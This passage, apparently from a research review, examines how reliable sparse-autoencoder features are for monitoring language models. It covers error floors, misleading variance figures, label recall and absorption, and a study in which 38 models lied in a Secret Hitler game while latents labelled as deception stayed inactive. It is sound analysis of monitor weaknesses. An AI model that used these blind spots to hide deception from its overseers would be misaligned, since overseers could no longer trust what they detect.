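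In real models, curvature and the number of dimensions change together from layer to layer, so the researchers separated their effects by training SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces. With more dimensions, the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. With more curvature, more error remained at the largest dictionary size. Only a few Gemma layers had enough dictionary sizes to estimate an error floor, and among those, layers with more curvature had higher floors. The evidence from real models is correlational, but together with the results from the artificial surfaces, it makes it plausible that an error floor can exist even without noise.

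If curved features explained the error floor, the floor would also be less mysterious, because the known ones represent things people name easily, such as weekdays and colours. An SAE's failure to reconstruct something is therefore poor evidence that people have no concept for it, and a linear error is poor evidence that they do.

### Variance as a guide to importance

The part of a model's activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct can matter a lot to the model's performance. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. SAE developers usually report how much variance an SAE explains, which encourages readers to treat the remainder as minor. An older measure compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage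 from setting the whole activation to zero. The same SAE scores 98.2% on it, but zeroing is so destructive that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how far the variance figure itself can mislead. In many models, a few entries of the activation take enormous values at certain tokens, which later layers use to direct attention. Up to 99.9% of the variance then lies along a single direction. An SAE that reproduces this one direction gets nearly all the credit available. If *w* is that direction's share of the variance, and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, the FVU for everything else is approximately:

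FVU(rest) ≈ FVU(total) ÷ (1 − *w*)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, 1 − *w* is about 1/890. Delisle and Tan's SAEs left only about 0.04% of its total variance unexplained, but 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models they tested, the unexplained share outside that direction ranged from 12% to 33%. A monitor's developers could therefore truthfully report that their dictionary explains 99.96% of the variance even though it misses a third of the variance outside the dominant direction, where most concepts would have to be.

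The dominant direction also makes unreliable a common way of choosing latents, which is to switch each one off and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents by this test had no close match when the SAE was retrained from a different random start, compared with about 27 expected for a random 50. Many different sets of latents can rebuild one direction, and chance determines which set an SAE learns. The latents in a set also cancel one another's side effects, so removing one disrupts the model even if it corresponds to no concept. A team that used this test to decide which latents to monitor could end up labelling and monitoring latents that arose by chance in training.

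Delisle and Tan repaired this fault by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, 73–99.5% of the top 50 latents then recurred across runs. Most of the error outside the dominant direction remained, although it fell by a third in Qwen and by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

Low-variance activity may also help a model distinguish similar values of a feature. Researchers often study a curved feature by projecting it onto the few directions along which it varies most, which gives a clean picture and leaves a remainder that looks like noise. Olah suspected that some of this apparent noise is essential. Neighbouring points on a curve are nearly parallel, and a model that has to distinguish them may add small variations in other directions to separate them. An SAE that discarded those variations would make the points harder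 to tell apart.

Dense latents present the opposite problem, being too active rather than too faint. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) defines them as latents active on more than 10% of tokens, and argues that they reflect real structure in the model. Some come in pairs that point in opposite directions, because latents cannot be negative and an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. The usual labelling method relies on a handful of texts with the highest values, which reveal little about a latent that is active on so many tokens. If a model had a persistent disposition that affected everything it wrote, the disposition could appear as a dense latent, and the label might describe some incidental property of the top examples.

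### Error terms in circuit tracing

A more ambitious use of SAEs is to trace how latents in one layer influence latents in later layers and finally the output, producing a graph called a circuit. Because the latents do not add up to the whole activation, some methods give each reconstruction error its own node. The graph then accounts for the whole activation, but the error nodes have no labels, and any influence that passes through them remains unexplained.

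Engels and colleagues describe these error terms as large enough to complicate the analysis. They tried to explain the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B using the SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into that layer, but could account for at most about 10% of the error. So even someone who reads every earlier label in the graph can rarely tell what an error node contains.

An error node can show that a model's decision, such as running a suspicious command, depended heavily on activity the SAE doesn't explain. A monitor that checks only whether listed latents are active would miss this. But an alarm based on influential errors would need to distinguish harmful cases from ordinary ones, and if large errors are routine, most of its alarms would be false.

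### Parts of the activations and parts of the model

Even an SAE with no reconstruction error could describe the wrong thing. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay written at Apollo Research, argues that methods which break up one layer's activations in isolation tend to find features of the *activations*, which are patterns that help summarise the numbers. These may not be features of the *model*, which are the parts its computations use.

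A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn structure that comes from the data and that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model receives two numbers that fall on a complicated curve throughout its training data, but it treats them as independent and never uses the curve. An SAE would still learn latents for the curve, because it is a real pattern in the activations. A monitor based on those latents could then report something that the model does not use.

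Training an SAE to use few active latents can also produce latents that don't match the features the model uses. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could learn "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", with two active for each object. It could also learn one latent for each combination, such as "red square", with only one active for each object. Training favours the second dictionary because it is sparser, even though the model treats colour and shape separately. Someone who found the "red square" latent, labelled it "red" and monitored it would miss every red circle.

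In one example from the essay, a layer uses ten neurons to approximate *x*², and later layers read only the one combination of those neurons that gives the answer. The other nine directions are by-products that also change with *x*, and nothing in the activations marks them as unused. An SAE would probably split this ten-dimensional space into several directions, none of which represents *x*². In a real network, thousands of such calculations overlap. The resulting latents could look interpretable, because each would be active on related texts, but still not match what later layers use.

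The essay applies this to monitoring, warning that such features may lack a clean causal relationship to what the model does and so mislead people who rely on them. This differs from missing a feature, because the monitor has a sensibly labeled latent that accurately reflects the activations, but the model's behavior depends on something else.

Several readers thought the title too strong, and one of the essay's writers agreed that the argument was not conclusive, which is why the title includes "may be". One reader pointed out that researchers can test whether the model uses a feature by altering the feature and watching the output. This test would expose a curve that the model ignores. It is worse at distinguishing a true feature from one that merely overlaps with it, because altering either would have some effect.

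Another reader defended SAEs as translations. If "red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red, the reader argued, they have the same combined effect on later layers as "red", and people have learned what the model represents even if they divided it differently. The reply was that raw neurons also contain all of the information, and that the whole task is to work out which combinations the model uses.

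Splitting a concept into several latents seems manageable for monitoring as long as the latents are few and somebody knows to combine them. Two latents for red things, for example, are easy to add to a list. But if an SAE has split "deceiving the user" into hundreds of latents, such as one for deception about tax law and another for deception about test results, a list of the ones people happened to find will miss some of the rarer combinations of deception and topic.

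The essay suggests using more information about how the model computes. Some existing methods learn dictionaries from several layers at once, or train latents to preserve the model's outputs as well as its activations. Apollo was also trying to split the model's weights into parts without starting from activations. The essay expresses doubt that the standard version of any public method handles all of the essay's examples. One reader raised a problem that would remain even if the weights were divided perfectly. A network that separates A from B may be safe or dangerous depending on what A and B are, and the weights could be the same in both cases, so someone still has to work out what the model's parts refer to in the world.

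## How far a feature's label covers what the feature does

Working out what an SAE's latents refer to means labelling them. An SAE often has tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to describe by hand, so language models write most of the labels. Anyone who adds a latent to a watch list because of its label assumes that, in text nobody has looked at, the label fits whenever the latent is active and the latent is active whenever the label fits. The usual methods test the first assumption far better than the second.

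### How latents get their labels

Researchers run the model on a large collection of text, record how active a latent is at each token, and keep the excerpts where it is most active. A language model reads these excerpts and writes a short description of what they have in common. The researchers then score the description by how well a language model can use it to predict the latent's activity on new text.

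*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to score a latent's label. In simulation, the language model uses the label to predict how active the latent will be at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. In detection, it picks out the excerpts in which the latent is active. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in an excerpt are the ones that activate the latent. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use the other two.

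Labels vary a lot in quality. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, labelled the latents of two SAEs, about 32,000 in each, and tested every label on 100 excerpts where the latent was active and 100 where it wasn't. The average detection score was 0.72 out of 1, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62.

Even a label with an excellent score can be a poor basis for a monitor. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 conversations are deceptive, and that a latent labelled "deception" behaves like this:

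| | Latent active | Latent inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Honest | 2 | 9,898 | 9,900 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The label fits 18 of the 20 cases in which the latent is active, so its precision is 90%. The latent is active in 18 of the 100 cases that fit the label, so the label's recall is 18%. A monitor that relied on this latent would miss the other 82 deceptive conversations.

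The problem would barely lower the detection score, because the deceptive conversations the latent misses are rare among those where it is inactive. If a judge who always recognises deception were given 100 active and 100 inactive conversations with the same proportions of deception, the judge would classify 90 of the active ones correctly. Fewer than 1% of the inactive conversations are deceptive, so the judge would also classify roughly 99 of those correctly, for a total of about 189 out of 200.

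### When a latent is inactive on text that fits its label

A label based on the excerpts that activate a latent most strongly may not fit those that activate it weakly. A latent might be most active on stories about cheating spouses but also, at a tenth of that strength, on poker, stage magic and surprise parties. If a monitor used this latent to detect deception, a high threshold would exclude these other topics but also miss any deception that activates the latent only weakly. Lowering the threshold would catch more deception, but the monitor would also flag a lot of harmless text about topics such as card games.

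In feature splitting, several specific latents replace a general one as dictionaries grow. A narrow latent can then end up with a label that is too general, such as "red" for a "red square" latent.

Absorption is harder to notice. A general latent remains in the dictionary but is inactive on cases that a more specific latent covers. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a latent for words starting with L, which may be inactive on "lion" because the dictionary also has a latent for "lion".

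This happens because training pushes the SAE to use few latents at a time. Suppose the model represents "starts with L" along (1, 0) and "is the word lion" along (0, 1), so that its activation for "lion" is (1, 1). An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both to reconstruct that activation. If the "lion" latent points along (1, 1) instead, it can reconstruct the activation alone. Both reconstructions are perfect, but training favours the second because it uses one latent instead of two. The model still represents that "lion" starts with L, but the latent labelled "starts with L" no longer activates on the word.

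By the same mechanism, if a dictionary had a latent for forged invoices, its general deception latent might stay inactive on them. The gap would not show up in the FVU or in the general latent's strongest examples.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often latents are inactive on text that should activate them. For each latent, they collected 15 short excerpts that activated it, most of them the strongest-activating ones they could find. They gave these excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini without a label for the latent and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it.

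They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well. But of 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on no more than a fifth. Label score and sensitivity were only weakly correlated (0.24).

A low figure could mean that GPT-4.1-mini had misunderstood the excerpts. To check this, the researchers had people compare new texts with the originals without knowing where each had come from. The annotators rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate their latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating excerpts. These rates are close, so a low figure mostly reflects how the latent behaves rather than a misunderstanding by GPT-4.1-mini.

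These figures probably understate the problem for monitoring. The test excluded latents that depend on long contexts and rare latents with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens of text. Together, these filters removed 79% of the latents in the million-latent SAEs. Sensitivity also measures a latent against its own examples, and its label may cover more than those examples do. In early trials, adding the automatic description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

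Larger dictionaries don't solve this. Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. It also fell with size in all seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues compared. More training data may not help either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found no steady improvement in label scores or absorption as training data increased from 5 million to 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption.

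### What a good label score is evidence for

A label can accurately predict a latent's activity without describing anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues showed this with Pythia, a family of open language models. They replaced all of a model's weights with random numbers with the same average and spread, so the resulting network had learned nothing. They then trained SAEs on its activations and labelled a sample of the latents.

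For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained version. Scores fell close to chance only in a control where each token's input was new random noise every time the token appeared. The gap between trained and random versions was clearer in the smaller models.

The likely reason is that a random network still treats the same word consistently. An SAE can learn a latent for the word "however", and a label that names the word will score very well. In the randomised models, latents tended to be active on one token or a few, whereas in trained models they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The score doesn't measure this difference in what the latents are about.

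Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the language models intact and froze parts of the SAE at random values. In one version, the dictionary's directions stayed at their random starting points. In another, they could move only until their cosine similarity with the starting point fell to 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. A third version froze the encoder, which largely determines where each latent is active.

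These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when researchers used single latents to detect known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers used latents to edit specific facts. Researchers therefore cannot use these scores to certify that an SAE has found the model's own features. The results don't show that trained latents are meaningless, because an allowance of 37 degrees leaves room for real learning.

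Researchers can check directly how many features an SAE recovers by using artificial data, where the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 features, some much more common than others, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones.

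Two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different dictionaries, which should not happen if SAEs find the model's true features. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the latents one-to-one and counted a match as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder directions and the dictionary directions. By this measure, SAEs for a small Pythia model shared 42% of their latents, and much larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

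Latents that the two SAEs shared had better label scores on average, but some unshared ones also had excellent labels. One unshared latent, whose label scored 0.87, was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its counterpart in the other SAE was a vague latent for characters inside longer words. Chance can therefore determine whether an SAE contains a particular easily described latent, including one that someone would have put on a watch list.

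The amount of training data matters more here. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, Ghosh and colleagues found that 2% of latents closely matched those of a reference SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that latents that change between runs contribute little to reconstruction. Groups of these latents cover much the same space each time, so the runs may only be dividing it up differently. That would preserve most of the information, but because a watch list identifies individual latents, a developer who retrains the SAE would have to build a new list.

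In the discussion of DeepMind's results, Marks agreed with another commenter that SAEs are more like clustering methods than methods for finding the model's true directions. Clusters can still be useful, but we can't rely much on a cluster's name to describe cases near its edge.

### Latents labelled as deception during lies

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested the labels that matter most for monitoring. They adapted the board game Secret Hitler, in which players hide which side they are on. The model reads an invented transcript of five rounds, in which it is the Fascist Leader and will win if the other players elect it president. In the sixth round, they demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. All 38 models lied at least once, though the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30.

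The researchers then examined Gemma 2 with one of Google's public SAEs. They searched its labels for words such as "deception", "manipulation" and "falsehood", and checked whether the matching latents were active during the lies. Four were inactive in most cases: "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts". Only a latent labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active.

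They also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by changing the strength of more than 100 latents, which they chose by hand for labels about deception, identity and concealment. This version of the game used snails and slugs instead of political parties. The model still lied about its side when the latent labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to either its minimum or its maximum. Turning down a deception latent fully never made the model tell the truth.

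This is direct evidence that labels can have low recall, but the experiment had few controls. The researchers didn't test the model playing the same game honestly. That comparison isn't needed to show that the four latents missed lies, but it is very important for the secrecy latent, which might be just as active when an honest player plays a game about secrets. The paper also doesn't report how often each latent was active. An appendix describes two of the four inactive latents as "consistently flagged", which might refer to the search of the labels or might contradict the main result.

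The prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win, and a false claim about one's side is a normal move in such a game. If Gemma represented the situation as playing a role, an inactive deception latent might be correct. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction prevents any conclusion about spontaneous deception. They also tested the latents on transcripts from an earlier study of insider trading, but GPT-4 had told those lies and Gemma was only reading them.

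The intervention had a better control, in which turning down a latent labelled "bananas" stopped the model from mentioning bananas. This showed that the method could suppress a topic, but preventing a word is easier than changing a decision, so another behaviour, such as refusal, would have been a fairer comparison. Changing single latents would also achieve little if the SAE had split deception among many of them. Suppressing three at once did sometimes stop the lying, but it badly damaged the model's coherence. Turning up a latent for "people falling for deception or trickery" could also make the model lie where it otherwise would not, so at least one label was somewhat related to the behaviour.

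The same paper reports more success without labels. The researchers gave Llama 149 prompts that invited insider trading and compared latent activity when it made the trade with activity when it refused. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters when plotted. The labels of the latents that differed most included "financial trading transactions" and "quantity fields in structured data", not deception.

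DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that these latents capture ethical decision-making, but a simpler explanation is that they reflect the wording of the prompts or the contents of a trade order. The researchers did not report detection accuracy on new prompts. With tens of thousands of latents and only 149 prompts, some latents would differ by chance.

Their subtitle calls current safety tools "blind", which is too strong. The activation test covered only latents chosen by searching for words in their labels, so it would have missed a latent that tracked lying under another label. Anthropic found the latents for its training monitor by comparing contrasting texts, and the "strategic manipulation" latent helped catch a real episode. Someone building a monitor should choose latents by their activity on examples and use the labels only as a guide.

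### A model built from named concepts

A developer could try to avoid these problems by deciding what the latents mean before training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Guide Labs did this with its language model Steerling-8B. They had language models tag millions of text excerpts, grouped nearly 14 million different tags into clusters, and had another language model name each cluster. They then used the resulting 33,732 named concepts to annotate the training text. Steerling-8B learns a direction for each concept and uses those directions to generate text.

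A language model can write a fluent name for a meaningless cluster, so the researchers tested whether people recognised the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that were unusually common in its texts. Nine annotators saw only these lists, wrote their own names for them and rated how clearly the words formed a concept. They judged the concept recognisable in 55% of responses, borderline in 27%, and incoherent or noisy in 17%.

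For 34 of the concepts, annotators then rated how well several names fit, without knowing who or what had written them. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. Names taken from similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them.

Machine-written names can be as good as human ones, but the test supporting this covered a tiny part of the vocabulary and compared names with word lists, not with the model's activity. In a separate test, a language model compared each concept's name with the words the concept makes Steerling-8B more likely to produce, and rated the match 3.77 out of 5 on average.

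These named concepts account for only part of what the model does. Just before choosing a word, Steerling-8B divides its final activation into three parts:

final activation = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The unnamed concepts are directions that the model learns without annotations, and they far outnumber the named ones. The named concepts, the unnamed concepts and a third part each add to or subtract from the score of every possible next word. Madsen and colleagues report that the named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the total size of these contributions, on average. That figure is an upper limit on the named concepts' share. If the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the third part contributed 1, 6 and 1 units to a word's score, the first two would together account for 87.5%, but the named concepts would supply only 12.5%.

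The division also comes after all the model's ordinary layers, so it can show which concepts made a word more likely at the last step, but not whether the earlier layers used those concepts. Even when a latent's name is fixed in advance, training to predict text can push information into the latent that the name doesn't describe, a problem called concept leakage. To limit this, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's own concept values with the annotated ones during training.

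For monitoring, the choice of vocabulary matters as much as the quality of the names. Nearly all of the vocabulary describes subject matter, and science alone makes up 38%. Only eight labels are in the category the researchers call alignment-relevant.

### Bad labels and latents that no short label fits

Some failures come only from the wording of the label. Pierucci and colleagues note that Russian requires speakers to distinguish lighter from darker blue, while English has one general word. A latent for the lighter shade might get the English label "blue" and then appear to miss many cases. Changing the label to "light blue" would fix that without changing the SAE.

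Tian and colleagues' measure helps identify such cases because it doesn't use the label. If a latent is reliably active on new texts like its examples but its label predicts its activity poorly, the problem is probably the label. When the researchers inspected such latents, most seemed easy to interpret, and their labels' low scores came mainly from noise in the automatic scoring. A labeller could write a better description after seeing texts that activate the latent weakly and similar texts that don't activate it.

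If the label scores well but the latent is inactive on many similar texts, rewording the label is less useful. A narrower label would describe the latent more accurately, but the monitor would still miss those texts. Its developers would have to find the other latents that cover them, or fit a probe to labelled examples.

A third kind of latent might reappear whenever researchers retrain the SAE but fit no short description, either because it combines unrelated things or because people have no concept for it. A monitor could still use the latent, identified by number instead of a label, if it had been active in earlier cases that someone had recognised as problems.

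The sensitivity test is least informative for latents of this kind, because it relies on a language model to identify what the examples have in common and write more like them. The human check covered only latents whose labels already scored at least 0.9. If neither the language model nor the annotators could recognise the pattern, a reliable latent would look faulty.

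## Experiments on machine concepts that had no human name

Pierucci and colleagues set three conditions for treating a structure inside a model as a possible concept with no human counterpart. Researchers must be able to find the structure again across a defined range of contexts. Changing it must have specific, repeatable effects on what the model computes or does. Descriptions of it must stay weak or keep changing while the structure stays the same. Their examples are hypothetical, but the conditions are useful for judging experiments that others have run.

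For the second condition, they recommend comparing the effects with those of random directions and testing on data not used to find the candidate. Otherwise, anyone who searches thousands of latents and many possible effects will find a few striking latent-effect pairs by chance.

A direction could arguably meet all three conditions without being a concept. Suppose a model has one direction for French text and another for tax law, and a researcher picks the direction halfway between them. Anyone can find it again, strengthening it reliably produces more French and more tax law, and descriptions of it will vary with the examples the labeller sees, but it is only two ordinary features added together. To rule this out, the researcher would also have to show that the model uses the combination as a unit.

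### Latents that track a property but don't control it

Skipping the second condition is risky because a latent can follow a pattern closely without being part of the mechanism, as Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) show in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*. They trained small transformers on three artificial languages and trained SAEs on the transformers' activations. Because they had written the languages' rules, they knew which properties a model would need to track.

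One language was arithmetic written with the operator first. In "+ × 2 3", for example, the plus sign needs two expressions and has only one so far (the product), so one more must follow. The researchers found a latent that was active exactly when one more expression was needed. If the model used this latent to count, forcing it to a high value should have made the model stop after one expression. On the four test prompts they report, which needed 1, 2, 4 and 8 more expressions, the model wrote the right number every time, whether they set the latent to its maximum, zero or the negative of its maximum. In a simple version of English, forcing a latent for adjectives to different values also had almost no effect on the mix of words or the grammar.

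The models produced valid text more than 99% of the time, so they tracked the count internally. The latent might have been a by-product of that computation, or the next layer might have recomputed the count from other information.

If these latents had tracked something people couldn't name, they would have looked like excellent candidates for machine concepts and been harder to rule out. Strengthening a latent for adjectives should make nouns more likely to follow, and the researchers could see that it didn't. When researchers can't name what a latent tracks, they have no specific effect to predict and have to look for any effect at all.

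Menon and colleagues then changed the SAE's training to reward latents that affect the output. Under the new objective, blending the latents of two words should blend the model's two original outputs in the same proportions. In English, latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs now had predictable effects. The method did not help with the other two languages, apparently because it favours features whose effect on the output is close to linear. So even a search designed to find features that affect the output can miss some of them.

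Failing the intervention test doesn't prove that a structure is unused, either. Researchers often test a direction by steering, which means adding it to the activations as the model writes. Braun (2025) explains in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering is unreliable even for many behaviours that people can name, and that on some inputs it has no effect or the opposite one. In Braun's study of 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality, steering worked better when the activation differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions. Braun suggests that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. A nameless structure could fail the test for the same reason and still influence what the model does.

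These experiments used two-layer models. Researchers have changed the behaviour of much larger models by altering single latents, such as the "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o. The formal-language results are therefore weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero is a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts because it learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract concepts from the program and teach them to grandmasters.

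AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. For each position they studied, the researchers took the line of play that the search preferred and several inferior lines that branched off at different points. They then looked for a vector *v*, with as few nonzero entries as they could manage, that scored the preferred line higher at every step *t*:

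*v·z*ₜ(preferred) > *v·z*ₜ(inferior)

Here *z*ₜ is the network's activation at that step. When a plan seemed to work by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality. The method needs no human labels, but it assumes that one direction can explain why AlphaZero chose a plan.

To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where AlphaZero and a somewhat stronger version of it chose different moves. They focused on layers where activations varied more across AlphaZero's games than across human games. In one of these layers, activations from 17,184 positions spanned 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games.

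This produced many vectors, which the researchers filtered in two ways, first by teachability. For each concept, they collected new positions that fitted the vector and looked for a "student", an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of those positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For the concepts they show, the student improved much faster than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

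The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's games and from the same number of directions taken from human games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's directions reproduced it more accurately at every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. However, the filter measures how people play, which can differ from what they know. A grandmaster might understand a plan but avoid it because it is hard to carry out under time pressure.

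### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried the puzzles unaided. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

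| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but with these counts the usual formula gives at least about 0.3. The gain is still more than twice that, so it probably isn't just luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

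It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Seeing a series of strange but strong moves might have taught them only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it is less likely with such experienced players. A comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped, as it did with the student networks.

One of the concepts shows how hard they are to put into words. In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop straight to a natural square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to the same square. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but this weakness allowed a later queen sacrifice for a long-term advantage. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to push a pawn in front of its own king, a plan the grandmaster called "not natural". This player solved none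 of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics to improve the pieces and restrict the opponent, but say their description may not capture it fully and that it isn't obvious what the examples have in common.

This fits the third condition, that descriptions stay weak while the vector stays fixed. The first condition also seems to hold, because the researchers could use each vector to find new positions. The second is less certain. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, reports that adding a concept's vector to AlphaZero's activations could help it solve puzzles on that theme, but the test used themes people had already labelled, not the newly discovered concepts.

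Schut and colleagues also count new ways of applying familiar knowledge as "superhuman knowledge". They suspect that AlphaZero differs from people partly in how it weighs factors such as material, space and king safety in a given position. Some of the 13 concepts may therefore be familiar ideas that AlphaZero weighs differently than people do.

### What a test of teachability leaves out

Filtering for teachability makes sense if the aim is to improve people's chess, but it removes the cases most relevant to monitoring. A concept that can't be taught through a modest set of examples is the kind that would stay off a human watch list, and this procedure would discard it before any grandmaster saw it.

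We can't infer from the study how many such concepts AlphaZero has. Choosing the students eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts because the student had to start out ignorant of the concept, so this figure is not the share that proved unteachable. The students were also neural networks of the same design as the teacher, so they may be able to learn concepts that people can't, or fail to learn concepts that people can.

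The grandmasters failed to improve on five concepts. In one of them, AlphaZero accepts having less material in return for space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson, then missed it in another afterwards. With only about four puzzles before the lesson and four after, the results can't show whether the concepts resist learning, the later puzzles were harder, or the lesson was too short.

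### New words for a language model

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued that existing vocabulary is inadequate for understanding AI and proposed giving models new words. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025).

Every word in a model's vocabulary has an embedding, the list of numbers that enters the network when the word appears. The researchers added a new word and trained only its embedding. They took 700 ordinary questions, added to each a request for the kind of answer named by the new word, and supplied answers with the intended quality, such as being one sentence long. Training adjusted the embedding until the request made such answers likely.

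They measured success by how much of the gap the new word closed between the model's usual answers and the training answers. Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training answers 1.2. With the new word, Gemma's answers averaged about two sentences, closing 98% of the gap. Across seven qualities, including flattery, refusal and giving wrong answers, an average of 92% of the gap was closed.

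The researchers then asked Gemma what the new words meant. Gemma had never seen the words defined, so it could have invented its answers. To check, they replaced the new word in the request with Gemma's own definition and measured whether the answers changed in the same way as they had with the word. Long definitions, which a second model compiled from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap on average. This is impressive, but some of the information in the definitions may have come from the style of the replies. For a word that made Gemma overuse "like", the second model may have noticed how often "like" appeared.

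Single-word synonyms did worse, and some of them were very odd. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, the same request reduced the median length from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms". Gemma also offered "record", but that word closed none of the gap.

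People already understand the concept here, brevity, but its connection to the word "lack" is unfamiliar. That is still a problem for monitors whose labels come from language models, because a model could use a word consistently in a sense that differs from the one a human reader would assume. Someone searching a list of latents for "short answers" would skip one labelled "lack".

In these experiments, people also chose nearly all the qualities first and then built an embedding for them, which is the reverse of searching for machine concepts. The result therefore doesn't show what distinctions Gemma was already using. The most interesting exception is a word for answers that Gemini considers more probable than a reference answer. People can state that test but can't easily say what such answers have in common. Gemma's answers passed it 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time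 with a handful of examples instead. Like Cappelen and Dever's "gloobish", the new word names a property but gives people little information about it.

### Writing examples for a direction

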